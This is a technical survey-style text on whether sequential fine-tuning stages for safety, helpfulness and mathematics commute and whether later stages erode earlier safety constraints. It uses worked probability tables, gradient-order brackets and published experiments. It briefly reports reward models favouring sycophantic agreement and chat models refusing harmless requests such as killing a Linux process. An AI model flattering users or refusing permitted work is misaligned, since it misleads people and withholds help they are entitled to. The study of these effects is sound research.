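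Diaconis and Zabell illustrate independence with a theft and four equally likely suspects. Evidence raises the probability that the thief is left-handed to 80%, and later evidence raises the probability that the thief is a woman to 70%. Exactly one suspect fits each combination of handedness and sex, so the two properties are independent and the order of the evidence does not matter. They prove that if two properties are independent, both orders give the same result for any choice of targets. For yes-no properties, the orders agree only if the properties are independent or, trivially, if the base already meets both targets. Properties with three or more categories can be dependent and still give the same result in either order for particular targets.

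Zero covariance is a weaker condition than independence when a stage rewards a score with several levels. Suppose 90% of answers are safe and all score 1, while half the unsafe answers score 0 and the other half score 2. The average score is 1 in both groups, so the covariance is zero and a very small tilt leaves safety unchanged. But a tilt that multiplies an answer's weight by nine for each point gives the three scores weights of 1, 9 and 81. The safe answers then have a total weight of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and the unsafe ones 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 81 = 4.1, so the share of safe answers falls from 90% to 66%. Shapira and colleagues warn of this effect, in which a few rare answers with very high rewards can reverse the direction of change as optimisation becomes stronger.

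The study tested for sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief, by measuring whether reward models scored agreement above correction across several models and data sets. Such gaps were common, and their direction predicted whether optimisation made the language model more sycophantic. This supports using the covariance test on real reward models, although the evidence covers only a single round of optimisation and not a sequence of stages.

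When a constraint covers many prompts, the relevant covariance is the one within each prompt, averaged over prompts. Pooling all the answers can mislead. For example, if a model refuses harmful requests in one line and answers ordinary questions at length, refusals will be shorter on average in the pooled answers, but this does not show that rewarding length will reduce refusals. That depends on whether refusals of a given harmful request are shorter than the model's other answers to that request.

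An "at least" constraint is easier to preserve, because exceeding the minimum doesn't violate it. If safe answers tend to be helpful, a later helpfulness stage also raises safety, so the earlier minimum still holds. The order of the stages may nevertheless affect the final model. In the earlier example, with minimum targets of 60% safe and 90% helpful, safety ended at 79.9% when the safety stage came first and at 74% when it came second.

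### Rewards with the previous model as reference

Now let each stage maximise a KL-penalised reward, with the model from the previous stage as its reference. Write ∝ for "equal after rescaling", π₀ for the base, and r_A and r_B for the two rewards. The exact optima are

π₁ ∝ π₀ exp(r_A/β_A),

π₂ ∝ π₁ exp(r_B/β_B) ∝ π₀ exp(r_A/β_A + r_B/β_B).

Addition doesn't depend on order, so the two stages commute exactly for any rewards and any base model, whether or not the properties are independent.

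*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) applies this calculation to three DPO stages, which train a model of images and text on easy, then medium, then hard examples. After any number of stages with the same β, the final model is the base model tilted by the sum of the rewards. The paper presents the sequence as a way to break a hard optimisation into manageable steps. The sum is the same in any order, so any benefit from putting easy examples first must come from the training process, which only approximates each optimum.

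The argument requires the rewards and the values of β to stay the same in both orders. If developers train the second reward model on answers sampled from the model produced by the first stage, swapping the stages changes the rewards, and the proof no longer applies.

An earlier constraint may not survive even when the stages commute, meaning that their order doesn't affect the result. Suppose the first stage multiplies the weight of every safe answer by nine and the second does the same for every helpful answer.

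| Model | Safe, helpful | Safe, unhelpful | Unsafe, helpful | Unsafe, unhelpful | Total safe | Total helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 50% | 60% |
| After the safety reward | 0.360 | 0.540 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 90% | 44% |
| After both, with the previous model as reference | 0.717 | 0.119 | 0.159 | 0.004 | 83.6% | 87.6% |
| After both, with the base as reference in stage two | 0.310 | 0.052 | 0.621 | 0.017 | 36.2% | 93.1% |

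Safety falls from 90% to 83.6%. The second stage gives safe answers an average weight of 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 = 4.2, because 40% of them are helpful. It gives unsafe answers, 80% of which are helpful, an average weight of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 = 7.4. The second stage therefore multiplies the odds of a safe answer by 4.2/7.4 ≈ 0.57. That factor doesn't depend on how strong the safety stage was, because that stage doesn't change the share of helpful answers within each group. To finish at 90% safe, the developer would need to reach about 94.1% in the first stage.

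The loss is also smaller when the behaviour is already close to certain. In Shapira and colleagues' formula for yes-no behaviours, the change contains the factor s(1 − s), where s is the rate of the behaviour before the stage. The same helpfulness reward that lowers safety from 90% to 83.6% would lower it from 99% to only about 98.3%.

### Why fixed targets and fixed rewards behave differently

A target stage multiplies the odds by a factor that depends on the model it starts from, whereas a reward stage with fixed β applies the same factor wherever it comes in the sequence. For example, training the base model to a 90% safety target multiplies the odds of a safe answer by 9, but the factor is 15 if the helpfulness stage has already run.

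Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey’s Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* recounts how philosophers arrived at this distinction. Some were troubled that Jeffrey's rule gave different answers when the same evidence came in a different order. In correspondence with Jeffrey in the late 1950s, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap pointed out that a new probability reflects old evidence as well as new. Using the same target probability in a different order therefore does not represent the same new evidence. Hartry Field showed in 1978 that multipliers on the odds represent the new evidence by itself, and that revisions with the same multipliers commute.

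One of Wagner's worked tables starts with two dependent yes-no properties at 30% and 50%. Moving the first to 50% and then the second back to 50% leaves the first at 48.9%. Reversing the stages with the same odds multipliers gives the same final table, but the second property is at 54.8% after the initial stage, not 50%. Jeffrey had tried to keep the ratio of new to old probabilities constant instead of the ratio of new to old odds. In the reversed order, this gave an intermediate table whose entries added up to slightly more than one.

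### Rewards with a fixed reference

If the second stage instead uses the original base model as its reference and is trained to the optimum, the safety stage has no effect on the final model. The second stage's objective, E[r_B] − β D(π‖π₀), contains neither the safety reward nor the model from the safety stage, so its optimum is the base model tilted towards helpfulness alone. That model is 36.2% safe, compared with 50% for the base model. If the safety stage comes second, the final model is 90% safe and 44% helpful, so the order of the stages matters.

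In practice, training starts from the safety-trained weights and usually stops before it reaches the optimum, so some of the safety training may survive. But in a stage of this type, the penalty for moving away from the original model works against the safety training, because increasing it moves the model back towards the base, whose safety rate is only 50%.

A fixed reference does not erase the earlier constraint if the later objective also includes the earlier reward. Maximising both rewards together, with departure measured from the base model, gives the same tilt as chaining the two stages. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, analyses a similar procedure that collects preferences in rounds. The procedure always measures departure from the original model, but in every round it refits the reward to all comparisons collected so far,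 so the old comparisons continue to influence each new model.

### Keeping the best of several answers

Some stages use a reward without an explicit KL penalty. They sample several answers from the current model, keep the one with the highest score and train the model to imitate the answers they keep. Shapira and colleagues show that this kind of selection multiplies each answer's probability by a power of its rank among the model's own answers. That rank changes whenever the model does, so applying the stages in a different order can produce a different model.

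In the four-answer example, suppose each stage keeps the better of two answers, breaks ties at random and imitates the result perfectly. Selecting for safety and then for helpfulness makes 67.5% of answers safe and 75% helpful. The reverse order makes 64% safe and 78.4% helpful. With safety first, the share of safe answers rises by 25 points to 75% in the first stage, then falls by 7.5 points in the second.

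### Absolute exclusions

An exclusion sets the probability of some answers to exactly zero. Removing all unsafe answers from the base leaves only safe ones, of which 40% are helpful and 60% unhelpful. Tilting the resulting model cannot restore the unsafe answers, because any multiple of zero is zero. The constraint therefore survives every solvable target stage and every KL-penalised reward stage that uses the previous model as reference, however unfavourable the covariance was in the original model. A reward stage solved to its optimum against the original base would bring the unsafe answers back, because the base still gives them positive probability.

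The order still matters when one stage excludes unsafe answers and another sets a helpfulness target. If the exclusion comes first, a 90% target gives a model that is entirely safe and 90% helpful. If the target comes first, the probabilities are 0.3 for safe, helpful answers, 0.075 for safe, unhelpful ones, 0.6 for unsafe, helpful ones and 0.025 for unsafe, unhelpful ones. Removing the unsafe answers then leaves the model 80% helpful. Giffin and Caticha found the same pattern with observed data, which rule out every other outcome. Imposing the data first and then an average gives the same result as imposing both at once, but imposing the average first generally does not.

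The order of two exclusions does not affect the final model. Nor does the order of an exclusion and a penalised reward, provided the reward stage uses the previous model as its reference. For example, if the reward stage multiplies the weight of helpful answers by nine, 85.7% of answers are helpful whether the exclusion comes before or after it.

Language models can only approximate an exclusion. A model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

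p(token i) = exp(score i) / Σ exp(score j).

Softmax computes each token's probability from the exponential of its score, which is zero only if the score is minus infinity. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so with finite scores and exact arithmetic, every possible answer keeps some probability. Dymetman uses softmax as his example of an exponential family, in which every member gives positive probability to every outcome that the base allows. Software can remove unlikely tokens during generation, but only after the model has computed its probabilities, and further training can move a removed token back above the cut-off.

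How well a near-exclusion survives depends on the later stage. Kang proves that a bounded reward can change an answer's probability only by a bounded factor. If the previous model is the reference, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and β = 0.455, no answer becomes more than nine times as probable in one stage. Unsafe answers with a total probability of one in a million can then reach at most nine in a million. Repeated stages weaken this guarantee, and six allow a combined factor of about 530,000. Training to a target has no such limit, because the tilt can be as strong as the target requires. Imitation has no such limit either, because its optimum depends only on the examples. A supervised stage on unsafe answers can therefore make them common, however rare they were before.

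The exclusion result also depends on measuring distance by KL divergence. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, compare it with Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability moves between outcomes and how far apart those outcomes are. In their example, the base consists of two equal clusters of numbers centred at −2 and 2, and the reward is highest at 2. The KL penalty makes the cluster at 2 more probable and the cluster at −2 less probable. With the Wasserstein penalty, the cluster at −2 moves to a new centre at 0, where the base had very little probability. A stage that uses a Wasserstein penalty could therefore produce answers that an earlier stage had excluded.

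### Targets that cannot both hold

Some pairs of targets cannot both be met. For a request to write working malware, every answer that does what the user asked may be unsafe. If a base model's probabilities for this prompt are 0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, no answer is both safe and helpful. The shares of safe answers and helpful answers can then add up to at most 100%, so no model can be 90% safe and 90% helpful on this prompt.

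Diaconis and Zabell give a general test for whether targets on two sets of categories conflict. The targets are incompatible if some group of categories from the first set and some group from the second have no outcome in common, but their target probabilities add up to more than one. Otherwise, some distribution meets all the targets.

When two targets are incompatible, the model meets the one it was trained on last. Training for safety and then helpfulness gives 90% helpful answers and 9.8% safe ones, and reversing the order swaps these figures. Repeating the two stages does not make the model meet both targets. Csiszár shows that alternating minimisation between two sets with no common point converges to the smallest divergence between them, which here means that the model keeps alternating between two states. It is close to 90% safe and 10% helpful after each safety stage, and the reverse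 after each helpfulness stage.

Penalised rewards avoid this failure because they don't require the model to reach a set level. If each stage makes answers with its target property nine times as likely relative to other answers, and uses the previous model as its reference, both orders give 54.9% safe and 43.9% helpful answers. The order therefore makes no difference, but the safety constraint is still lost, since the safety stage alone would have given 90% safe answers.

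In a softmax model, the safety and helpfulness targets can be nearly incompatible and still have a joint solution. One exists even if the base model gives an answer that is both safe and helpful a probability of only one millionth. The solution's divergence from the base is about 10.6, compared with 0.86 in the original four-answer example, because at least 80% of the probability must move to an answer that the base almost never gives. Training once on each target still leaves safety at 9.8%. Alternating between the targets takes ten stages to bring both rates within a tenth of a percentage point of 90%.

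### Constraints on different prompts

The examples so far concern two properties of answers to the same prompt. Many later stages use prompts that have nothing to do with the earlier constraint. For a set of prompts in which prompt x has share ρ(x), the divergence between two models is an average over prompts:

D(π‖π_ref) = Σ ρ(x) D( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ).

The expected reward is also an average over prompts. If the model can have any distribution for each prompt, regardless of the others, the optimum for one prompt doesn't depend on the rest. Shapira and colleagues state this idealisation and solve for each prompt separately, and Kang's solution has the same form.

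Suppose stage A trains refusals on harmful requests, stage B rewards correct answers to mathematics problems, and the two sets of prompts don't overlap. Stage B offers no reward on harmful requests, so staying as close as possible to its starting model means leaving the answers to those requests unchanged. Stage A likewise leaves the mathematics answers unchanged. The stages therefore give the same result in either order, and each preserves the other's constraint, whether they use targets or rewards with the previous model as reference.

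Partial overlap causes limited damage. If 2% of the harmful requests used to measure safety also appear in the later stage, the overall refusal rate can fall by at most two percentage points, even if the model stops refusing all the shared requests.

The exact theory therefore predicts that training on mathematics data with no harmful requests will not reduce safety, so the refusal rate on harmful requests should stay the same however long the training lasts. A fall larger than the noise between runs would have to come from something the theory leaves out. The most obvious candidate is that a network uses the same weights to answer all prompts.

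The theory also implies that safety training cannot damage how a model responds to harmless requests. Some chat models have refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which is evidence against the theory if their safety data contained no such programming questions.

The table gives the predictions for two stages solved exactly. Unless otherwise noted, both stages cover the same prompts, and each reward stage uses the previous model as its reference.

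| Case | Do the stages commute? | Does the second preserve the first constraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact targets, independent properties | Yes | Yes |
| Exact targets, dependent yes-no properties | No, unless the base already meets both | Only if the first stage happens to meet the second target too |
| Minimum targets, safe answers tend to be helpful | Not in general | Yes |
| Penalised rewards | Yes | Not in general; safety falls from 90% to 83.6% in the example |
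| Penalised rewards, original base as reference | Not in general | Not in general; safety falls to 36.2% in the example |
| Best of several answers, then imitation | Not in general | Not in general |
| Exclusion, then a compatible target | Not in general; 90% or 80% helpful in the example | Yes |
| Exclusion, then a penalised reward | Yes | Yes |
| Incompatible targets | No | No |
| Targets or penalised rewards on separate prompts | Yes | Yes |

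## Why updates to shared weights depend on order

The prediction that mathematics training does not change refusals assumes that the answers to each prompt can change independently, which shared weights do not allow. The exact theory also assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers. A network with a fixed number of weights cannot, so it may be unable to represent the exact projection. The theory also describes optima, whereas the result of a stage that stops early depends on where training started and what path it took.

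### A model with two weights

A model with two weights, u and v, can show the problem. It has one harmful request to refuse and one mathematics problem to solve. The log-odds of a refusal (the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of not refusing) are u, and the log-odds of a correct mathematics answer are v − u. Both weights start at zero, so the probabilities of refusing and of answering correctly both start at 50%. Each fine-tuning stage trains one of the two tasks, using gradient descent to reduce half the squared distance between that task's log-odds and a target of 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 90%.

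The safety stage changes only u. The mathematics stage lowers u and raises v by equal amounts, because both changes improve its answer equally.

| Stages, each trained to convergence | u | v | Refuses the harmful request | Solves the mathematics problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Safety | 2.2 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| Safety, then mathematics | 0 | 2.2 | 50% | 90% |
| Mathematics | −1.1 | 1.1 | 25% | 90% |
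| Mathematics, then safety | 2.2 | 1.1 | 90% | 25% |
| Setting that meets both targets | 2.2 | 4.4 | 90% | 90% |

The mathematics stage removes the whole effect of the safety stage, even though the prompts are separate and, under the exact theory, either order should end with refusals and correct answers both at 90%. Stopping the mathematics stage halfway would leave refusals at 75% and correct answers at 50%.

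A setting that meets both targets exists, but neither sequence reaches it. If the developer froze v at zero and trained only u, no such setting would exist, because raising one rate would lower the other. So even when some distribution meets both targets, a particular network may be unable to produce one that does.

### Measuring a weight change by its effect on the answers

The *Fisher information matrix*, F, relates a small change of weights to the KL divergence it causes. Let ∇ log p(y|x) be the list of rates at which the log-probability of answer y to prompt x changes as each weight increases. F is the average of ∇ log p(y|x) ∇ log p(y|x)ᵀ over prompts and over answers drawn from the model. For a small weight change δ, the average divergence between the new model and the old one is

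D ≈ ½ δᵀFδ,

with an error of third order in the size of δ, as Rostami, Chen and Hosseini (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, state. The two directions of the divergence agree to this order.

A yes-no answer with probability p contributes to each entry of F an amount equal to p(1 − p) times the product of the rates at which its log-odds change with that entry's two weights. In the two-weight model, the rates for u and v are (1, 0) for the harmful request and (−1, 1) for the mathematics problem. At the start, with the two prompts equally common, F has diagonal entries of 0.25 for u and 0.125 for v and off-diagonal entries of −0.125. Raising u alone by 0.2 produces a divergence of 0.005. Raising both weights by 0.2 is a larger change but produces a divergence of only 0.0025, because it leaves the mathematics answer unchanged.

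Raising u and v equally gives the lowest divergence over the two prompts of any small update that raises refusals by a given amount. The exact projection also produces this update. Ordinary gradient descent raises only u because it doesn't use F. A KL penalty computed on the harmful request alone would not correct this, because the penalty is the same for both updates.

The approximation is accurate only for small changes. If a probability on one prompt rises from 50% to 90%, the Fisher matrix computed at the start gives a divergence of about 0.60, while the true value is 0.37.

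### One small step on each data set

Two gradient steps update the same weights, so the first changes the point at which training computes the second. The *gradient* of a loss gives how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and gradient descent moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The *Hessian* is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. It describes the curvature of the loss, which is how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes.

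θ₀ denotes the starting weights and η the step size. At θ₀, the losses on data sets A and B have gradients g_A and g_B and Hessians H_A and H_B.

1. A step on A gives θ₀ − ηg_A.
2. At this new point the gradient of B is no longer g_B. The weights have moved by −ηg_A, so the gradient is g_B − ηH_B g_A, plus terms of order η².
3. A step on B from there gives θ_AB = θ₀ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A, plus terms of order η³.
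4. Exchanging A and B gives θ_BA = θ₀ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_A g_B, again plus terms of order η³.
5. Subtracting cancels everything the two orders have in common:

θ_AB − θ_BA = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + terms of order η³.

The expression in parentheses is the Lie bracket (or *bracket*) of the two updates, and η² times it is the leading term of the weight difference. The bracket is zero if neither step changes the other's gradient, or if the two changes are equal. If both weight changes are computed separately from θ₀ and then added to it, as in model merging, the result is θ₀ − ηg_A − ηg_B, which does not depend on order.

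In the two-weight model, let A be the safety data and B the mathematics data. The initial gradients are g_A = (−2.2, 0) and g_B = (2.2, −2.2). Multiplying by the Hessians gives H_B g_A = (−2.2, 2.2) and H_A g_B = (2.2, 0), so the bracket H_B g_A − H_A g_B is (−4.4, 2.2). With η = 0.1, the predicted difference is η² times the bracket, or (−0.044, 0.022).

Computing the steps one by one confirms this. Training on safety first moves the weights to (0.22, 0), and training on mathematics then moves them to (−0.022, 0.242). Training on mathematics first moves them to (−0.22, 0.22), and training on safety then moves them to (0.022, 0.22). Subtracting the second result from the first gives (−0.044, 0.022), with no remainder because both losses are quadratic.

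The refusal rate rises to 55.5% after the safety step, then falls to 49.5% after the mathematics step. In the reverse order, it ends at 50.5%. The mathematics step therefore lowers the refusal rate by about six percentage points, while reversing the order changes the final rate by only one.

To leading order, a step on B changes the loss on A by −η times the dot product of g_A and g_B, so the loss on A rises when this product is negative. That increase is proportional to η, whereas the effect of order is proportional to η², so halving the step size roughly halves the increase and quarters the order effect. Two short stages can therefore give nearly the same result in either order, even though the later one still weakens the earlier constraint.

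### How well the bracket predicts real models

The dot product of the bracket with the gradient of a target loss, times η², estimates how much that loss differs between the two orders. Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya (2025), in *Commute Your Domains*, used this estimate to identify where in training a change of order would help, and tested the method on a toy problem and on bilingual pre-training. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, used it to forecast the difference before training in either order, and tested the forecast on several language models.

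The tests trained a model on two kinds of data, in both orders, and measured its loss on a third kind. One set of tests used task categories from Dolly, a collection of instructions and answers, for supervised fine-tuning. Another used parts of UltraFeedback, a collection of preference pairs, for DPO. Both trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with about 1.5 billion weights. A third set continued next-token training on 17 kinds of text, such as Wikipedia, legal opinions and computer code, with four models of 1 to 8 billion weights. In the language models, the main tests trained only two weight matrices in the last layer. They used plain gradient descent, with the same batches of data whichever kind came first.

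| Training | Steps on each data set | Better order predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 98.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20 | 73.1% |
| DPO | 1 | 98.9% |
| DPO | 20 | 72.2% |
| Next-token training, Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 93.0% |
| Next-token training, Llama-3.2-1B | 20 | 81.5% |
| Next-token training, Llama-3.2-1B | 50 | 65.3% |

In the next-token tests, the bracket's accuracy ranged from 82% to 92% across the four models, compared with 50% for guessing. On Llama-3.2-1B, a simpler score based on gradient similarity reached about 78%, against 92% for the bracket, so the curvature terms improve accuracy. With three data sets, comparing all six orders by their pairwise scores identified the best one in 87.5% of trials.

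Sweeney suggests protecting an existing ability by using its loss as the target. The bracket would then show which order damages the ability less, but not whether the ability survives, since most of the damage is first order in η and the same whichever update comes first.

A follow-up paper, *Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026), tested whether the order of training can be identified from the weights. The test uses the base model, the two data sets and the two finished models. It computes the dot product of the bracket with the difference between the finished models' weights, and a positive result assigns the first model to the order A then B. After one step on each data set, the test was right in 66 of 72 cases across four models, including all 36 cases with the two larger ones. When only one finished model was available, it did no better than chance on three of the four models.

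The trace of training order faded quickly with further training. Sweeney took pairs of Qwen-3-4B models trained in opposite orders and gave both models in each pair the same updates on a third kind of text. The trace began in the predicted direction in 18 of 20 runs. In those 18, the median share remaining was 27% after four updates, 14% after eight and 7% after sixteen. In some runs the trace changed sign.

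All of these results concern a few small steps, whereas a real training stage often has thousands, and there are signs that the approximation fails well before that. If each data set supplies k identical batches, the theory predicts that the gap between the two orders grows as k². On Qwen-3-4B, the measured gap was within 1% of the prediction at one step but only 74% of it at eight. With fresh batches at every step, which is closer to normal training, the gap by eight steps had grown about threefold on the same model and 57-fold on the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B, compared with the predicted 64-fold.

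However, order effects can become large over a long run. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained networks on arithmetic modulo 9,973 with 0.3% of the possible inputs. With either of two fixed orders of the examples, repeated on every pass, networks reached 99.5% accuracy on new inputs within 659 passes. With the same examples reshuffled for every pass, accuracy was 0.3% after 5,000 passes. LeDoux attributes about 85% of the cumulative size of the gradients to order, even with shuffling, but shuffling makes most of these contributions cancel. The experiment is evidence that small order effects can accumulate, but it varied the order of examples within one task and so does not estimate the size of order effects between stages.

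### Optimisers with memory

The derivation assumes that each step depends only on the current weights and the current data. AdamW, a standard optimiser for fine-tuning, also uses past gradients. It keeps a running average of them, called momentum, and bases each step on that average. It also keeps a running average of their squares and uses it to scale the step for each weight.

Momentum alone is enough to change the result. Suppose the optimiser updates its average by m ← 0.9m + 0.1g and then moves the weights by −ηm, starting from m = 0. After one step on A and one on B, the average has used the gradient of A twice and that of B once. If η is small enough for the gradients to stay nearly constant, the total movement is −η(0.19g_A + 0.10g_B). In the reverse order it is −η(0.10g_A + 0.19g_B). The difference is

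θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ −0.09η(g_A − g_B),

which is proportional to η instead of η². An early gradient has more effect by the end because it has spent longer in the running average. For the two-weight model with η = 0.1, this reverses the earlier ranking, and refusals end slightly higher when the safety step comes first.

*Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) proves the general result for optimisers whose memory advances by a fixed amount per step. On Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion weights, the order effect grew as η to the power 1.988 under plain gradient descent and 0.998 with momentum added. This helps explain why, under AdamW, the original bracket predicted the better order in only 57.1% of trials after 20 steps on each data set. A version of the bracket that also tracks the optimiser's memory predicted the weight difference itself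 better. After one AdamW step on each data set, the predicted and actual differences pointed in almost the same direction (cosine 0.998).

The first-order effect depends on the optimiser carrying memory from one data set to the next. If a developer starts every stage with a fresh optimiser, each stage makes the same first-order change wherever it comes in the sequence, so those terms cancel again. Sweeney cites measurements by Sevetlidis and Pavlidis in which sensitivity to order collapsed when the optimiser was reset.

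Data order still matters within a stage, and it adds noise to any comparison of training recipes. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B for 512 AdamW steps on two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 random orders of the data for each. Depending on the learning rate, between 16.5% and 43.7% of comparisons between single runs ranked the two mixtures differently from the average.

### Training each task to convergence

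At the opposite extreme, each stage trains until its loss reaches zero. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) solve this case exactly for linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs. They assume that the model has more weights than each task needs, and that some setting of the weights fits all the tasks at once.

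For such a model, the weights that fit a task perfectly form a flat set, such as a line or a plane. Each gradient is a combination of the task's input vectors, which are perpendicular to this set. Gradient descent therefore moves only perpendicular to the set and ends at the point nearest to where it started. Training on a task to convergence is a projection that minimises ordinary distance between weights instead of KL divergence between answers. If the model trains on several tasks in sequence, the Pythagorean theorem again ensures that no stage increases the distance to weights that fit every task.

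The two-weight model follows this rule. It meets the safety target on the line u = 2.2 and the mathematics target on the line v − u = 2.2. The lines cross at 45°, at the setting that meets both targets.

With two lines at an angle θ, the loss on the first task is easy to work out:

1. After training on the first task, the weights lie on its line at some distance d from the crossing point.
2. Training on the second task projects them onto the other line, at a distance d cos θ from the crossing point.
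3. From there, the distance back to the first line is d cos θ sin θ.

With inputs of length one, the squared error on the first task is d² cos²θ sin²θ. It is zero at 0° and 90° and largest at 45°, at a quarter of d². At 10° or 80° it is 2.9% of d². Tasks interfere little when they are nearly identical, because the second stage hardly moves the weights, and when they are nearly perpendicular, because it moves them almost parallel to the first task's line.

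Tasks with several examples can have several such angles between them, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one task's inputs and any direction in the other's. Each later one is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already used. Evron and colleagues prove that training on the second task causes no forgetting of the first, for every possible set of labels, if and only if all principal angles are 0° or 90°.

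As with exact targets on distributions, the two stages commute exactly when the second never disturbs the first task. Let P₁ and P₂ be the matrices that project onto the two solution sets, with weights measured from a setting that fits both tasks. If the second stage never disturbs the first task, projecting onto the first set again changes nothing, so P₁P₂P₁ = P₂P₁. The left side is symmetric, so P₂P₁ equals its transpose, P₁P₂, and the stages commute. Conversely, if the stages commute, then P₁P₂P₁ = P₂P₁, so the second stage preserves the first task. With shared weights, this condition concerns the angle between the tasks in weight space, and separate prompts do not guarantee an angle of 90°.

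Repeating the two tasks changes the angle at which the error is largest. After n rounds, the squared error on the first task is d²(cos²θ)²ⁿ⁻¹ sin²θ. After ten rounds, it is about a millionth of d² at 45° but 1.7% of d² at 10°, and it is largest at about 13°. Similar tasks do little damage in one pass, but they bring the weights towards a joint solution very slowly.

A model can forget far more over a long sequence of tasks than over any pair. Suppose ten tasks have solution lines that cross at one point, at angles of 0°, 10°, 20° and so on up to 90°, and the model is a distance d from that point after training on the first task. If it then trains directly on the last task, it forgets nothing, because the two lines are perpendicular. If it trains on all ten in order, each step shortens the distance to the crossing point by only 1.5%, and the squared error on the first task ends at 76% of d².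 Evron and colleagues use a similar construction to show that a model can lose almost everything it learned from earlier tasks, even though one setting of the weights fits them all.

This suggests putting dissimilar tasks next to each other. Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, tested the idea by always choosing the remaining task that would move the weights furthest. On random regression problems and on image classification on top of a fixed network, this reduced the average loss faster than a random order. But they also constructed collections of tasks on which a single pass in this order leaves a substantial loss, however many tasks there are. Random orders avoid that failure on average. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) proves an upper bound on the expected loss of random orders that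 shrinks as the number of tasks grows, the first such bound for orders that visit each task only once.

These theorems apply to neural networks only where a linear approximation holds, as it does for very wide networks whose internal features barely change during training. Fine-tuning can change both a language model's features and the angle between two tasks.

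## Experiments that train safety, helpfulness and style in different orders

To distinguish whether two training stages commute from whether the second preserves the first objective, an experiment has to run the same stages in both orders and score both objectives after each stage. Comparing the two final models shows whether order matters. The change in the first objective's score during the second stage shows whether that objective survives.

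### Supervised stages

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, compared supervised fine-tuning on a safety task followed by a capability task with the reverse order. They trained the 7-billion-weight base version of Meta's LLaMA 2 for 100 steps on each task and averaged the results over three random seeds.

The experiments used three safety tasks. In ToxiGenQA, the model judges whether a statement about a demographic group is toxic. BBQ contains multiple-choice questions that tend to bring out social stereotypes, and the right answer is often that the question can't be answered from the information given. SaFeRDialogues trains the model to reply gracefully to a user who has objected to something unsafe. The capability tasks were ARC (school science with four options), CommonsenseQA (five options) and CommonsenseQA 2.0 (yes or no).

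| Safety task | Capability task | Points the safety task lost when it came first | Points the capability task lost when it came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGenQA | ARC | 6.87 | 0.10 |
| ToxiGenQA | CommonsenseQA | 3.98 | −0.05 |
| ToxiGenQA | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 38.05 | 9.29 |
| BBQ | ARC | 43.45 | 1.02 |
| BBQ | CommonsenseQA | 46.85 | 16.87 |
| BBQ | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 13.52 | 7.37 |
| SaFeRDialogues | ARC | 3.21 | 0.38 |
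| SaFeRDialogues | CommonsenseQA | 0.84 | −0.03 |
| SaFeRDialogues | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 4.36 | −1.00 |

In all nine pairs, the safety task lost more points when it was trained first than the capability task did when the order was reversed. The average loss was 17.9 points for safety and 3.8 for capability.

Part of this asymmetry comes from how far each score was above chance. Guessing scores about 50% on CommonsenseQA 2.0, and training brought the model to only 61%, so it had about 11 points to lose. BBQ training removed 7.4 of them, or two thirds. In the reverse order, BBQ lost 13.5 of its roughly 65 points above chance, or a fifth. CommonsenseQA 2.0, the capability task, therefore lost a larger share of its points above chance than BBQ did.

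In the closest theoretical case, two stages trained on separate prompts should give the same result in either order and preserve each other's constraints. The experiment contradicts both predictions. Final accuracy on BBQ was 97.7% when BBQ training came after ARC training and 54.6% when it came before, so the order mattered, and ARC training did not preserve what earlier BBQ training had taught. Ung and colleagues scored both tasks in both orders, so their design can test the two predictions separately.

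They suggest that a shared question-and-answer format helped preserve the capability scores. But the safety scores fell more after training on tasks with a similar answer format. BBQ, which has lettered options, fell 43 points after training on ARC and 47 after CommonsenseQA, which also have lettered options, but only 14 after the yes-or-no task. ToxiGenQA, which has two possible answers, fell 38 points after the yes-or-no task and at most 7 after the lettered ones. Every ARC and CommonsenseQA question has a correct option, so training on them may teach a model to stop replying that a BBQ question can't be answered. If so, the two stages train nearly the same behaviour in opposite directions, even though their prompts differ.

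Ung and colleagues' own explanation is curvature. If the first stage has converged, its gradient is close to zero, and the leading term in the later rise of its loss is

½ Δᵀ H Δ,

where Δ is the weight change during the second stage and H is the Hessian of the first task's loss. This is at most half the largest eigenvalue of H times the squared length of Δ. Across the six tasks, that eigenvalue accounted for 85% of the variance in average forgetting, and it was highest for BBQ and ToxiGenQA. Curvature after the first stage can't explain why ToxiGenQA lost 4 points to one task and 38 to another, since that depends on the direction and size of Δ as well.

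When training on CommonsenseQA 2.0 followed training on ToxiGenQA, accuracy for the worst-affected demographic group fell 10 points more than the average. However, a third stage of training on 5% of the original safety data nearly restored the safety score, with little loss of performance on the capability task. Repeated projection similarly moves a model towards meeting both constraints, although the third stage here trained the model to imitate examples.

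### Preference stages on chat data

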